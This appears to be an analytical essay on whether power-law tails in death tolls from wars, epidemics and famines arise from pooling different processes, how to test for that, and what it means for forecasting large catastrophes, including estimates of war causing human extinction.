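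Fitting one curve to all diseases at once doesn't show that they share a distribution, because a mixture of different distributions also lies on one curve. Only separate fits for plague, smallpox and other diseases could show whether they do.

Marani and colleagues' exponent of 0.71 is about twice Corral's. Part of the difference comes from measuring intensity, which can be low for an epidemic that kills many people over several decades. The choice of curve also matters, because a generalized Pareto curve is flatter at small sizes and only approaches its final slope at larger ones. A pure power law fitted to it from a low threshold will therefore give too small an α, and the estimate will rise as the threshold is raised. Marani and colleagues found that their shape parameter hardly changed when they varied the minimum intensity forty-fold.

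Some evidence points to heavy tails within single diseases. Hanson cites an exponent of 0.26 for whooping cough and measles, lower than the exponent for Corral's whole list. But Marani and colleagues say the earlier work on power laws for single diseases relied on short records and small populations. A power law among local measles outbreaks would be weak evidence about a disease that kills tens of millions.

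Corral describes epidemics explicitly as a mixture. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one infected person infects at the start of an outbreak. In the simplest branching model, where each case produces a random number of new cases, there are three regimes:

- If R₀ is below 1, outbreaks die out and their sizes have an exponential tail.
- If R₀ is exactly 1, sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2.
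- If R₀ is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit.

If ρ(R₀) is the density of R₀ across epidemics, the pooled density of sizes is

f(x) = ∫ f(x | R₀) ρ(R₀) dR₀.

Pooling alone can produce a spurious power law, even if outbreak sizes for each disease have an exponential tail. Suppose that each case infects a Poisson-distributed number of others, and that R₀ = 1 − ε for some small ε > 0. Then f(x | R₀) is roughly proportional to x^(−3/2) · e^(−ε²x/2). If R₀ varies smoothly from disease to disease, with some values arbitrarily close to 1, integrating over ε replaces the exponential with a factor of x^(−1/2). The pooled density therefore falls as x^(−2), which gives α = 1, the same exponent as Steinhardt's line.

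Corral prefers a different mechanism, in which large epidemics provoke countermeasures that may lower the reproduction number until it stays near 1. This would give α = 1/2. He calls the model highly idealized and notes that superspreading, where a few people infect very many others, could raise the exponent. His estimates of 0.34 and 0.45 are closer to 1/2 than to 1, but this is only weak evidence against pure pooling because missing small epidemics would also lower the estimates.

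Epidemic data can also mix historical periods, since medieval outbreaks spread differently and met weaker countermeasures. Corral tested one form of this mixing by keeping only the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, which excludes the Black Death and COVID-19. The exponent fell only slightly, from 0.344 to 0.325. The heavy tail therefore doesn't depend on combining medieval and modern epidemics, or on including the deadliest one on record.

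### Wars as a pool

The Correlates of War list pools four kinds of war: between states, within a state, between a state and a group outside its borders, and between groups that aren't states. Clauset's exponent for wars between states is 0.53, compared with 0.63 for all four kinds in Chatterjee and Chakrabarti. The two fits use different methods to choose a threshold, so the difference means little, but separating out wars between states doesn't make the tail thinner.

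Even a dataset made up only of wars may pool different processes if it spans many centuries. In *Pinker versus Taleb*, a conference talk about whether war has declined, Spagat (2017) doubts that one fixed process has generated wars since Boudica's revolt against the Romans. Cirillo and Taleb deny that they assume a single process, but they fit one curve to 2,000 years of conflicts. Spagat adds that they had refused to share their data, so others couldn't check their list of conflicts.

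His coin example shows why a good fit to pooled data is weak evidence that the parts are alike. Suppose a coin gives 250 heads in 500 tosses, then changes and gives 35 heads in the next 50. The total of 285 heads in 550 tosses is well within the range of chance for a fair coin, because the first 500 tosses outweigh the last 50. But testing the last 50 separately reveals the change, since a fair coin would give a result that lopsided only about once in 150 tries.

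Spagat reports that Clauset tested wars separately by fitting a model to wars between states from 1823 to 1945. Clauset couldn't reject the hypothesis that the same process generated the later wars. Spagat replies that failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it, and expects that a test on the same data wouldn't reject a decline in war either. Splitting the wars by period therefore gives no sign that they pool different processes, but the test might have missed a difference.

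*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019) compares the deaths in single events, such as attacks and clashes, with the totals for whole wars. The exponent is typically about 1.5 for events within a war and between 0.5 and 0.7 for whole wars, so the tail is much heavier when each data point is a war.

They used a simulation to show that the two figures are compatible. For each of 1,000 artificial wars, they drew an exponent from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and a number of events from a lognormal distribution. They generated the events, added up the deaths in each war, and fitted power laws to the totals in samples of 100 wars. The fitted exponents clustered between 0.5 and 0.7.

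This procedure sums events as well as mixing wars, and summing alone wouldn't lower the exponent. If every war had n events with the same power-law tail, a very large total would almost always come from one very large event, so

P(total > x) ≈ n · S(x) for large x.

The total deaths per war would have the same exponent as the events, 1.5, if wars did not differ in their number of events and in their exponents. These differences lower it. A war with a hundred times as many events tends to be at least a hundred times as deadly. The effect of the exponent can be even larger. With 1,000 events of at least one death each, a war with α = 1.5 has about 3,000 total deaths, while one with α = 0.5 typically has more than 3 million. About one simulated war in 40 has an exponent of 0.5 or less.

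Spagat and colleagues attribute the heavy tail to wars that combine many events with an unusually large share of deadly ones. Their simulation varies both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Their explanation also doesn't make the power law across wars spurious in the strict sense, because the events within each war already follow a power law. But the exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 describes the collection of wars, not how deaths are distributed within a typical war.

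The heavy tail remains even when the data are split more finely. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* divides the armed conflict in Colombia into segments and finds an approximate power law in each, with α varying around 1.5. Some of that variation correlates with the combination of armed groups in a segment. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* finds exponents mostly between 1.5 and 2.5, with lower values in periods of more severe violence. It describes the statistical support as weaker than one would like, since there are few events and their death tolls are often unreliable.

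War is therefore partly a pooled category. The exponent rises from about 0.6 for whole wars to about 1.5 for events, which makes the mean finite rather than infinite if sizes have no upper limit. None of these splits has isolated a thin-tailed process. Supporters of the pooling explanation could still propose a finer split, such as events involving a single armed group and one kind of weapon, but they would need data that separate those events.

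### Deaths with several causes

Splitting disasters by cause also requires assigning each death to a single cause. Steinhardt's list counts the Taiping Rebellion once as a war and once as a famine, and many other disasters could appear under two headings. The mixture formula does not cover such events, because it assigns each event to exactly one process.

War tolls depend heavily on which deaths historians include. Cirillo and Taleb note that the toll for the siege of Jerusalem includes famine, while the tolls for some other wars include only direct military victims. Cirillo and Taleb also include violence by the regimes of Stalin and Mao against their own citizens. They use 73 million deaths for the Second World War, whereas *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which counts battle deaths, uses 16.6 million.

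Indirect deaths from famine and disease can make a war several times as deadly, but they don't seem to be the reason war deaths have a heavy tail. In the table, the datasets that focus on battle deaths have exponents between 0.53 and 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 that Cirillo and Taleb get with their broader tolls.

Epidemics and famines have no equivalent of a battle-death count. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* extracted 5,338 records of epidemics from a Chinese compendium that runs to 1911. Of these, 611 also mention famine, 564 drought and 245 floods. A famine can weaken people until they die of infections, and an epidemic can leave too few healthy people to bring in the harvest. A historian with only a total death count can't divide it between the two.

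If a crisis kills through war, hunger and disease, its death toll is the sum of three quantities, and the tail of the sum follows whichever has the heaviest tail. A cause with a thin tail can then appear heavy-tailed because the events listed under it include crises in which most deaths had another cause. For example, classifying the Taiping Rebellion as a famine could add a very large event to the famine list even if most of its victims died for other reasons.

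The boundaries between events are just as uncertain. Marani and colleagues merge overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, so several plague outbreaks in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe count as one epidemic. PRIO's 1,957 entries for 63 years are probably too many to be separate conflicts, and many may be single years of longer ones. Spagat and colleagues found that 36% of the entries in the event data for Angola's civil war combined several incidents. When they removed these entries, the p-value for the power-law fit rose from 0.14 to 0.81.

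## How to test whether a pooled tail is an artefact

The sizes of past events alone can't show whether a straight line on a log-log plot comes from one heavy-tailed process or from a pool of thin-tailed ones. A gamma mixture of exponentials has the same survival function S(x) as a single Lomax process, so no test that uses only a list of independent sizes can distinguish them, however long the list is.

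A second event from the same process makes the two cases distinguishable. In the gamma pool with a = 1 and b = 1 million deaths, suppose that one event has killed more than x people. The chance that another event from the same process also exceeds x is

(b + x) / (b + 2x),

which is 50% at 100 million deaths. If a single Lomax process produced everything, the first event would tell us nothing about the second, and the chance would be 1%.

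Einmahl and He (2023), in *Extreme Value Inference for Heterogeneous Power Law Data*, define a quantity that helps distinguish a tail produced by pooling from one already present in the individual sources. It is roughly the chance that, when a source has produced a very large event, a second draw from that source is also very large. In their main model, this chance stays above zero when a wide spread of scales across sources produces the tail. It goes to zero when the individual sources have power-law tails and their scales vary less. They say it isn't clear how to estimate this quantity from one sample alone, but that a second draw from every source would be enough.

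Real data rarely include exact duplicates, so one study paired earthquakes that were close together on the map but at least a year apart. It split each pair between two groups and sorted each group into fifths by energy. For each fifth of the first group, it then calculated the share of earthquakes whose partners were in the same fifth of the second. If location made no difference, each share would be about 0.2, and the five would add up to about 1. The sum was 1.66, a statistically significant difference. This shows that places differ in the size of their earthquakes, but not that the earthquakes of any one place have a thin tail.

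Data on how each event unfolded can also help, because mechanisms that produce the same distribution of sizes can have different dynamics, as Shalizi (2009) points out in *How the Distributions Got Their Tails*. One of his examples is a set of piles that start at random times and all grow exponentially at the same rate, which gives a power law. If disasters worked like this, monthly death counts would show the exponential growth, but a list of final tolls would not.

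### Fitting a power law and its rivals

The sizes alone can't show whether a pooled tail is an artefact, but they can rule out some explanations, so it makes sense to start with them. Clauset and colleagues give the usual procedure. For each possible x_min, the analyst fits α by maximum likelihood and measures the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed S(x), then chooses the x_min with the smallest gap. The analyst next simulates many lists from the fitted power law, refits each one, and rejects the power law if 10% or fewer of the simulated lists have a larger gap than the real data.

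A list that passes is compatible with a power law above x_min, but a pooled list can also pass. The Lomax distribution is not an exact power law above any threshold, yet Clauset and colleagues found that their method recovers the right exponent for curves of this type given enough data. Short lists pass even more easily. In their simulations with 100 events or fewer, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 for samples from a lognormal and even from an exponential. The threshold is also hard to estimate, since good estimates required about 1,000 events above it in their tests.

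The analyst next compares the power law with other curves fitted to the same events, most usefully the lognormal, the stretched exponential and a power law with an exponential cut-off. They then calculate how probable the data are under each curve and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Tests on war data give an example of the results to expect. Of 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, Clauset and colleagues kept the 70 above their estimated threshold and got α = 0.7 ± 0.2. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.20) and fitted clearly better than the exponential. The lognormal and the stretched exponential fitted slightly better than the power law, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The threshold was 2.1 ± 3.5 deaths per 10,000 people.

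None of these outcomes shows that the tail comes from pooling. If the exponential fits worse, that rules out a single exponential process but not a mixture of several. If the cut-off model fits best, that would be consistent with either a pool with a largest typical size or a single process limited by the world population.

### Refitting by cause and shuffling the labels

The next step is to label every event with its cause and repeat the fits for wars, famines and epidemics separately. If the exponential fits each cause but not the pool, pooling probably produced the heavy tail. Splitting the data can leave too few events for this test. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 for a reliable exponent, and the largest category in Steinhardt's list of 85 events has 33.

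Separate fits will always differ somewhat, so the differences need a test of their own. A permutation test works as follows:

1. Fit one exponent to the whole list and then one to each cause, and record how much the separate exponents improve the likelihood.
2. Shuffle the cause labels among the events and repeat the calculation.
3. After several thousand shuffles, count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

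Shuffling leaves the pooled curve unchanged, so the test doesn't assume that the curve is a power law.

A simpler version of the test uses only the counts from Steinhardt's strict set, where none of the eight famines is among the five deadliest of the 17 events. If we shuffle the cause labels at random, the chance that no famine is in the top five is 126 in 6,188, or 2%. The earlier figure of one in 900 was smaller because it relied on the pooled 1/r curve being right. Any of the three causes could have stood out, so we multiply the 2% by three to get 6%.

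A small p-value would show that event sizes differ between causes, but not that any cause has a thin tail or that these differences produced the line. The differences could also come from the historical record. If one cause is concentrated in centuries with better records, its list will contain more small events. Shuffling cause labels only within the same period removes this problem but leaves fewer possible shuffles.

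A large p-value doesn't make pooling safe either. Segerfors (2015), in *Spurious Heavy Tails*, studied the problem for banks and insurers, which may estimate rare losses by pooling small samples that look alike. He combined two samples from normal distributions, whose tails are thinner than exponential. There was a considerable risk of wrongly concluding both that the samples had the same variance and that the pooled sample had a heavy tail when one standard deviation was about twice the other, the total was below 100 observations, and one sample made up about three quarters of it.

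If three quarters of the values in a pool come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, then 1.2% of the pool lies more than three pooled standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a single normal distribution. In a sample of 80, the expected number of such values is about one instead of 0.2. One extreme value can make the tail look heavy, while the 20 values from the wider distribution may be too few to show that the variances differ.

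### Counting the processes in a mixture

If the labels are missing or too coarse, the analyst can subtract the list's cutoff from each death toll, fit a mixture of a few exponentials to the results, and check how many exponentials the data support. For exponential processes, subtracting the cutoff changes only the mixing weights.

In *Long-tailed distributions of inter-event times as mixtures of exponential distributions*, Okada, Yamanishi and Masuda (2020) used such mixtures to model the time between a person's successive emails, messages or meetings. The distribution of these times has a long tail, possibly because people switch between a few states, each with a constant rate of activity.

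More components always allow a closer fit, so the method needs a penalty for complexity. The usual penalties, AIC and BIC, assume that each distribution corresponds to only one set of parameters. Mixtures violate this assumption because, for example, two components with the same mean give the same curve however the weight is split between them. Okada and colleagues therefore assign every observation to its most likely component and then apply the minimum description length principle. This selects the model that gives the shortest combined encoding of the data, the assignments and the model itself.

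Okada and colleagues used description length to choose the number of components in each mixture, usually between one and four across their seven data sets. They compared the mixtures with power laws by likelihood instead, and did not conclude that either was better. The mixture beat a power law fitted to all the observations in five of the seven data sets. A power law fitted by the method of Clauset and his co-authors beat the mixture in all seven, but only above its own threshold, which excluded between 10% and 94% of the observations.

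The description-length method would be simple to extend to a power law. If x follows a power law above x_min, then ln(x / x_min) follows an exponential with mean 1/α, and the method already includes a formula for the description length of an exponential. The analyst would apply that formula to the values of ln(x_i / x_min) and add Σ ln x_i to convert the result back to the original scale.

If the mixture fits better, a few thin-tailed processes are enough to describe the sizes. These processes may not exist, because a sum of exponentials can approximate many smooth curves, including the Lomax. One check is to compare the components with the events' known causes. If most events assigned to the largest component are epidemics, that component may represent a real process, whereas a random mix of causes would suggest that it only helps fit the curve.

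The procedure is also unreliable in small samples. In *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models*, Bee and Santi (2025) simulated samples in which 90% of the values came from a lognormal and 10% from a generalized Pareto with ξ = 0.5, or α = 2. With 500 values, the median estimate of ξ was about 0.4. With 100 values it was about −1.1, which implies a maximum size. On average only ten of the 100 values came from the heavy-tailed component, and the fitting algorithm sometimes failed to converge. A mixture fitted to 85 catastrophes could miss a real power law in the same way.

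### Letting the tail depend on covariates

Splitting a list into groups wastes data when the groups share part of their distribution. A regression keeps all the events together and lets the tail depend on covariates such as cause, region and century. For a pure power law, the logarithm ln(x_i / x_min) is exponential with rate α_i, so the analyst can set

ln α_i = c_0 + c_1·z_i,

where z_i is a covariate, and estimate c_0 and c_1 by maximum likelihood. If c_1 is clearly different from zero, the exponent varies with z.

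This regression can mislead when the processes differ in typical size and have no exponent at all. A more direct test uses the generalized Pareto distribution, with the same ξ for all events and a scale β that varies:

ln β_i = c_0 + c_1·z_i.

The analyst fits the model twice, once with a single scale β and once with β depending on the covariates. If ξ is about 1 in the first fit and close to zero in the second, differences in scale produced the heavy tail. If ξ hardly changes, the tail is still heavy within the groups, but the analyst cannot tell whether the processes themselves are heavy-tailed or the covariates miss most of the variation in scale.

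Even that result can be misused, because with enough covariates every event gets almost its own scale and the tail disappears whether or not it is an artefact. Duration is also a poor choice of covariate, because a disaster may last longer for the same reasons that it kills more people.

Einmahl and He cite a 1990 paper by Davison and Smith that used this kind of regression, with linear trends in both the shape and the scale of a generalized Pareto distribution. Einmahl and He's own theory instead concerns the exponent of the average distribution, which is the exponent of the pool, and it allows the individual distributions to differ greatly.

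Under their theory, the standard error formula α/√n gives too large a value when differences in scale produce the tail, provided that the same set of processes would generate the next list of events. For a pool of exponentials with α = 1, the correct standard error is about 30% smaller than the formula gives. A pooled exponent can therefore be estimated quite precisely even though no single process has that exponent.

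Two newer papers continue this theoretical work. *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data* (Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler, 2026) studies estimators based on average excesses over a high threshold. *Extreme Value Statistics for General Heterogeneous Data through the Average Tail* (He and Einmahl, 2026) again uses the average tail.

### What 85 events can reveal

It is hard to tell from a short list of events whether a tail is pooled. The table illustrates this by comparing a pool of three exponentials, with means of 1, 10 and 100, to a power law with α = 1 that has the same number of events above x = 1. The last two columns assume that the list includes only events above x = 1. This is closer to Steinhardt's list, which starts at 0.1% of the world population. On that scale, x = 100 is 10% of the population and x = 1,000 is all of it.

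| Size x | Expected events above x, 85 draws from the pool | Same, from the line | Pool, if all 85 exceed 1 | Line, if all 85 exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 85 | 85 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.04 | 0.00008 | 0.09 |

The pool's curve falls steeply only beyond x = 100, and three quarters of lists of 85 draws have no event that large. Almost half have no event from the process with mean 100. A list that followed the straight line would usually have no events above 1,000 either, so their absence isn't evidence of a bend. The list would need about 3,000 events above x = 1 before the absence of any above 1,000 counted against the line at the 5% level.

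Formal tests do little better. Above x = 1, the largest gap between the pool's S(x) and the best-fitting power law is about 0.034. With 85 events in that range, the goodness-of-fit test rejects the power law only if the gap exceeds about 0.10. Lowering that limit to 0.034 would take about 800 events.

Description length has the same problem. Each event above x = 1 adds about 0.018, on average, to the log-likelihood advantage of the true model, a pool of three exponentials, over the power law. With 85 events the average advantage is about 1.5, but a common approximation puts the penalty for the pool's four extra parameters at 8.9. The method would therefore usually choose the power law. The average advantage would equal the penalty at roughly 600 to 700 events.

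The sizes of Steinhardt's 85 events can rule out a single exponential process. Even if the average event killed 3% of humanity, each event would have only a one in 8,000 chance of being as large as the Black Death under an exponential. But the sizes can't distinguish a power law from a lognormal or from a pool of a few exponentials.

Comparing the catastrophes by labeled type could be somewhat more informative. With 33 wars and 28 famines, and exponents near 1, a difference of about 0.5 between the two exponents would be two standard errors. The 15 epidemics allow only a cruder comparison, and the 6 cases of forced labor and 3 natural disasters are too few to fit.

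The regression on scale is more promising. With 85 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2 when ξ is 1 and about 0.1 when ξ is 0, before allowing for the covariates. A fall from 1 to 0 would therefore be detectable. But if famines in different societies differ widely in scale, controlling for cause alone won't bring ξ down to 0, and the result will be ambiguous.

Pairing events could help detect differences that sorting by cause misses. An analyst could match each event with another of the same cause in the same region, as Einmahl and He did with earthquakes. With about 42 pairs, their sum of shares would vary by chance by about 0.3 around 1, so a value of 1.66 would be just detectable. The pairs would have to exclude linked disasters, such as a famine that continues an earlier one, because the link itself would make them look alike.

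No published study seems to have applied this sequence of tests to a list that pools wars, famines and epidemics. The closest applications pool other kinds of data. *Extreme Value Estimation for Heterogeneous Data* finds a power law in losses across US stocks and attributes it largely to differences in volatility between the stocks. *Unified extreme value estimation for heterogeneous data* examines a power law in COVID-19 cases and deaths per million people across countries, but it pools countries affected by one disease rather than different causes of catastrophe.

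## When a pooled tail is still the right forecast

A forecaster often has to estimate how large a disaster will get before anyone knows its cause. Suppose an event in the pool of three exponential processes, with means of 1, 10 and 100, has reached x = 10 and is still growing. The process with mean 10 produces 80% of the events that get this far, and the process with mean 100 produces nearly all the rest. The chance of passing 100 is 0.012% if the event came from the process with mean 10 and 41% if it came from the process with mean 100. A forecaster who can't tell which process produced the event should average the two chances, weighted by those shares, which gives 8%.

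The pooled curve gives the same answer, because S(100) / S(10) is 8%. Over many such events, 8% would pass 100. The heavy tail accurately describes this forecaster's uncertainty, even though no process in the pool has a heavy tail. Once the forecaster learns the cause, the pooled forecast is no longer right, because the probability is then either 0.012% or 41%.

### Exchangeable events

Statisticians call events exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that a forecaster who saw the same list shuffled would make the same forecast. Anyone who would worry more if the Black Death had happened ten years ago isn't treating the events as exchangeable. Events can be exchangeable without sharing a cause. Someone with an unlabeled list of death tolls can treat wars, plagues and famines as exchangeable, but someone who knows the cause of each toll may be able to do this only for events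 with the same cause.

Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then drew every event independently from it. The forecast for the next event is therefore a mixture, the average of the candidate distributions, each weighted by its probability.

Uncertainty about a single process can also produce this kind of mixture. Suppose the sizes of all famines in one country follow the same exponential distribution, but nobody knows its decay rate λ. If the forecaster's uncertainty about λ follows a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the forecast probability that the first famine exceeds size x is (1 + x/b)^(−a). This is the same Lomax curve that comes from pooling processes with different decay rates.

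The two cases diverge once there are data. After n famines that killed T people in total, the gamma distribution for λ has shape a + n and rate b + T, so the forecast becomes

S(x) = (1 + x / (b + T))^(−(a + n)).

Each famine raises the tail exponent by one. With a = 1 and b = 1 million, the forecaster starts with a 9.1% chance that a famine will kill more than 10 million people. After ten famines that kill 10 million people in total, the chance is 0.08%. This is 18 times the chance under an exponential process with a mean of exactly 1 million, because ten events leave some doubt about λ. But if every event came from a different process, and the forecaster already knew the distribution of scales, ten events would leave the chance at 9.1%.

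More evidence shrinks a heavy tail that comes from ignorance, but not one that comes from real variety. The tail for a list of catastrophes probably comes from both, since nobody knows how widely their scales vary.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that not knowing the variance of a global warming forecast could make the expected loss from climate change infinite. If the forecast is a normal distribution with an unknown variance, averaging over the variance can give Student's t, which has a power-law tail. Weitzman combined such a tail with a common assumption about welfare, that losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus objected that the result needs special assumptions about welfare as well as a heavy tail. Robert Pindyck showed that if losses are limited, a fat tail doesn't always justify more spending than a thin one.

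These objections concern the value of the loss and don't change the forecast's heavier tail. The infinity never arises for death tolls, because they can't exceed the world population. A bigger problem for catastrophe forecasts is that the far tail depends on prior beliefs that a short list of past events can hardly correct. In the famine example, it depends on how likely the forecaster thought a λ close to zero was before seeing any famines.

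Taleb applies the same averaging repeatedly in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. If the standard deviation of a normal distribution is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 rather than exactly 1, a value above 4 becomes about 60 times as likely. The estimate of the standard deviation has an error, the estimate of that error has its own error, and so on. If these errors don't shrink at each step, the tail keeps getting heavier.

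### What has to stay the same

A forecast for the coming decades needs rates as well as sizes. If process i produces r_i events a year, the yearly rate of events above x is

R(x) = r_1·S_1(x) + r_2·S_2(x) + … .

The historical curve remains the right forecast as long as all the rates and size distributions stay the same and the sum gains no new terms. We can see how much each condition matters by assuming the three-process pool produces one event a year on average and changing one term at a time.

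| Change | Events a year above 10 | Above 100 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.0033 | 0.0000004 |
| The process with mean 1 becomes half as frequent | 0.041 | 0.0033 | 0.0000004 |
| The process with mean 100 becomes twice as frequent | 0.049 | 0.0066 | 0.0000008 |
| The mean of 100 rises to 200 | 0.042 | 0.0055 | 0.00006 |
| A new process has mean 1,000 and 0.0009 events a year | 0.042 | 0.0041 | 0.00033 |

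Halving the frequency of the smallest process has no visible effect on large events, but it changes all the mixing weights. The total falls from 1 event a year to 0.55. A forecaster who multiplied the new total by the old S(x) would expect 0.0018 events a year above 100, which is 45% too low. A forecaster using Steinhardt's list may make this mistake, because the famines on it, which are mostly smaller, became rare after 1950.

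At the top of the range, changes in size matter much more than changes in frequency. Doubling the frequency of the largest process doubles the rate of events above 1,000, while doubling its mean multiplies that rate by almost 150. We can learn little about either change from historical data. *Great power war*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports about two wars between great powers per century over the past 500 years. At that rate of 2% a year, the chance of having no such war in the roughly 80 years since 1945 was 20%. The long peace therefore favours a lower rate over 2% by at most five to one, even if the lower rate is zero.

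In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller described clearer evidence that the rate of smaller conflicts changes. He found that the rate at which states start conflicts showed no general decline over the past two centuries, but fell by more than 50% at the end of the Cold War. He also noted that some wars spread across borders. Recent wars are therefore a better guide to next year than old ones, so the wars in the list aren't exchangeable for a short-term forecast. This matters less for a long-run average.

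### A bet on larger processes

The new process in the last row of the table is ten times as large as the largest existing one and a tenth as common. Its mixing weight is 0.0009, and adding it shrinks the other three weights by less than 0.1%. S(1,000) rises to about 0.00033, which lies on the line of slope −1 extended from x = 100. The curve now stays nearly straight up to 1,000 and falls steeply after that.

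Extending a pooled line therefore assumes that larger processes exist which have not yet produced an observed event, and that they continue the historical proportion between frequency and size. The data may provide almost no evidence about this. A list of 85 events above x = 1 would contain no event from the fourth process 83% of the time.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the fourth process exists should average over the two possibilities. If there is a 10% chance that it exists, S(1,000) is 0.000033, which is a tenth of the value on the line but 80 times the value for the three-process pool. The forecast falls below one in a million only if the forecaster is more than 99.8% sure that the fourth process doesn't exist. I doubt that a list of past disasters could justify that much confidence.

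The bet gets harder to defend near the size of humanity. If x = 1 stands for 0.1% of the world population, the cutoff of Steinhardt's list, the average event from the fourth process would kill everyone. At his rate of 0.08 events a year above the cutoff, the process would cause an extinction about once every 16,000 years, or about 19 times in the roughly 300,000 years humans have existed. Our survival is weaker evidence against such a process than it seems, because nobody could have survived to record an extinction. Still, it suggests that a process of this size would have to be new, such as nuclear war or advanced AI, and the historical proportion gives no particular reason to expect a new process to fall on the line.

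### Shared mechanisms and dragon kings

The bet would have a better basis if disasters of different kinds grew in the same way. One possible shared mechanism is a cascade, in which each failure can trigger others. In 1987, Per Bak and two other physicists proposed that some systems keep returning to a critical state, where a small disturbance can set off a chain reaction of almost any size. They called this self-organized criticality. The sizes of the chain reactions follow a power law.

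Simple growth can have the same result. Let a disaster start at size x_min, grow exponentially at rate g, and face a constant chance μ per unit of time of coming to an end. It exceeds x only if it lasts longer than ln(x / x_min) / g, so

S(x) = e^(−μ·ln(x / x_min) / g) = (x / x_min)^(−μ/g).

This is a power law with α = μ/g. Small disasters then come from the same process as large ones but stop earlier, so their frequency is evidence about the frequency of larger ones. Wars, epidemics and famines would all need about the same ratio of μ to g for one line to fit them. The separate exponents for wars and epidemics overlap, but the few famines in Steinhardt's strict set suggest a steeper tail. Growth must also slow as fewer people are left, so even a shared mechanism wouldn't justify extending a straight line to extinction.

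Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter are sceptical of such arguments in general. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes their view in *Science* that we almost always know too little about mechanisms for a power law to be scientifically useful. It also mentions their point that sums of many heavy-tailed quantities generally have power-law tails. If so, a straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence that different disasters share a mechanism.

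The physicist Didier Sornette argues that the very largest events often have mechanisms of their own. He calls them dragon kings, "king" because they are far larger than the rest, as a king's fortune is far larger than his subjects', and "dragon" because they are different in kind. One of his examples is Paris, which is much larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest.

In a mixture, a dragon king comes from a rare process whose events are typically very large and happen more often than the line implies. If the fourth process produced 0.009 events a year instead of 0.0009, the rate above 1,000 would be ten times the value on the line. Without that process, the rate would be far below the line. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* treats a power law as a reasonable starting point because the tail might flatten beyond the data, as it would with dragon kings, or steepen.

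Steinhardt's strict list is too short to identify a dragon king. On his line, each event that kills more than 1% of humanity has a 1% chance of being at least a hundred times larger than that threshold, so the chance that at least one of 17 such events is that large is 16%. Even an event that killed all of humanity wouldn't have been a significant outlier at the 5% level.

### War and human extinction

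Estimates of the chance that a war will kill everyone depend almost entirely on how the tail continues beyond the data. In his book *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths per war. According to Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction* (2023), his curve gives any war a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing at least 8 billion deaths. These figures imply an α of about 0.5, close to the 0.53 that Clauset found for wars between states.

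Stephen Clare, a researcher on great power conflict, turned this into a forecast for 77 years. He doubled the 3 in 10,000, partly because wars also kill civilians, and assumed that a war starts every two years. He also put a 65% chance on peace having become more durable, in which case wars are 80% rarer and half as likely to cause extinction. The result is a 0.95% chance of extinction, or about 1 in 8,000 a year.

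Clare himself criticised Braumoeller's model for drawing every war from the same distribution, although a border dispute between China and India could escalate much further than one between Belize and Guatemala. A forecast about all wars over 77 years needs that mixture, though using it to forecast either dispute would be an error. Extrapolating to 8 billion battle deaths is harder to defend than the pooling, because that is nearly 500 times the toll of the Second World War.

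Grilo used yearly deaths instead of deaths per war. He took the share of the world population that died as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014, kept the tenth of years with the highest shares, and fitted 111 types of curve to them. For his preferred estimate he assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. In 2024 he repeated the analysis with Brecke's catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000.

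| Estimate | Curve | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clare | power law for deaths per war | 1 in 8,000 |
| Grilo, 2023 | Pareto, highest 10% of years | 1 in 8,000 |
| Grilo, 2023 | generalized Pareto, same years | 0 |
| Grilo, 2023 | median of the 100 best-fitting curves | 1 in 16 trillion |
| Grilo, 2024 | power law, highest 48% of years | 1 in 8,000 |
| Grilo, 2024 | power law, highest 32 years | 1 in 110 billion |
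| Grilo, 2024 | generalized Pareto, highest 10% of years | 1 in 2,900 |

Grilo prefers the very low estimates. He argues that the observed tail bends downward, that a power law wrongly allows more deaths than there are people, and that extreme value theory favours the generalized Pareto. But the generalized Pareto gave zero in his first analysis and one of the highest figures in his second, where he considered it a poor fit. He also acknowledges that the theory applies to the deaths themselves, but that in 2023 he fitted the curves to their logarithms. His Pareto curve therefore isn't quite a power law for deaths, and its close agreement with Clare may be partly luck.

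Clauset, who commented on the 2023 analysis, objected that the largest events are the most subject to chance, so the plot can bend at the end even when the true distribution is a power law. He added that a high R² doesn't show a good fit for heavy-tailed data, and that extreme value theory holds only in the limit of infinitely many events. He concluded that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Clauset's own model of wars between states gives a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years, but his paper doesn't extend it to extinction.

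Using single years as data points also means that the curve rests on far fewer independent events than it seems to. About 20 years make up the top tenth of the 1816–2014 data, and 12 of them belong to the two world wars. The 2024 estimate of 1 in 110 billion may have the same weakness. The highest years in its data fall during the Thirty Years' War, and the death tolls for the top 30 or so years all lie between about 0.6% and 1% of the world population. If most of those years come from that one war, the steep slope mainly reflects how evenly its deaths were spread over its years.

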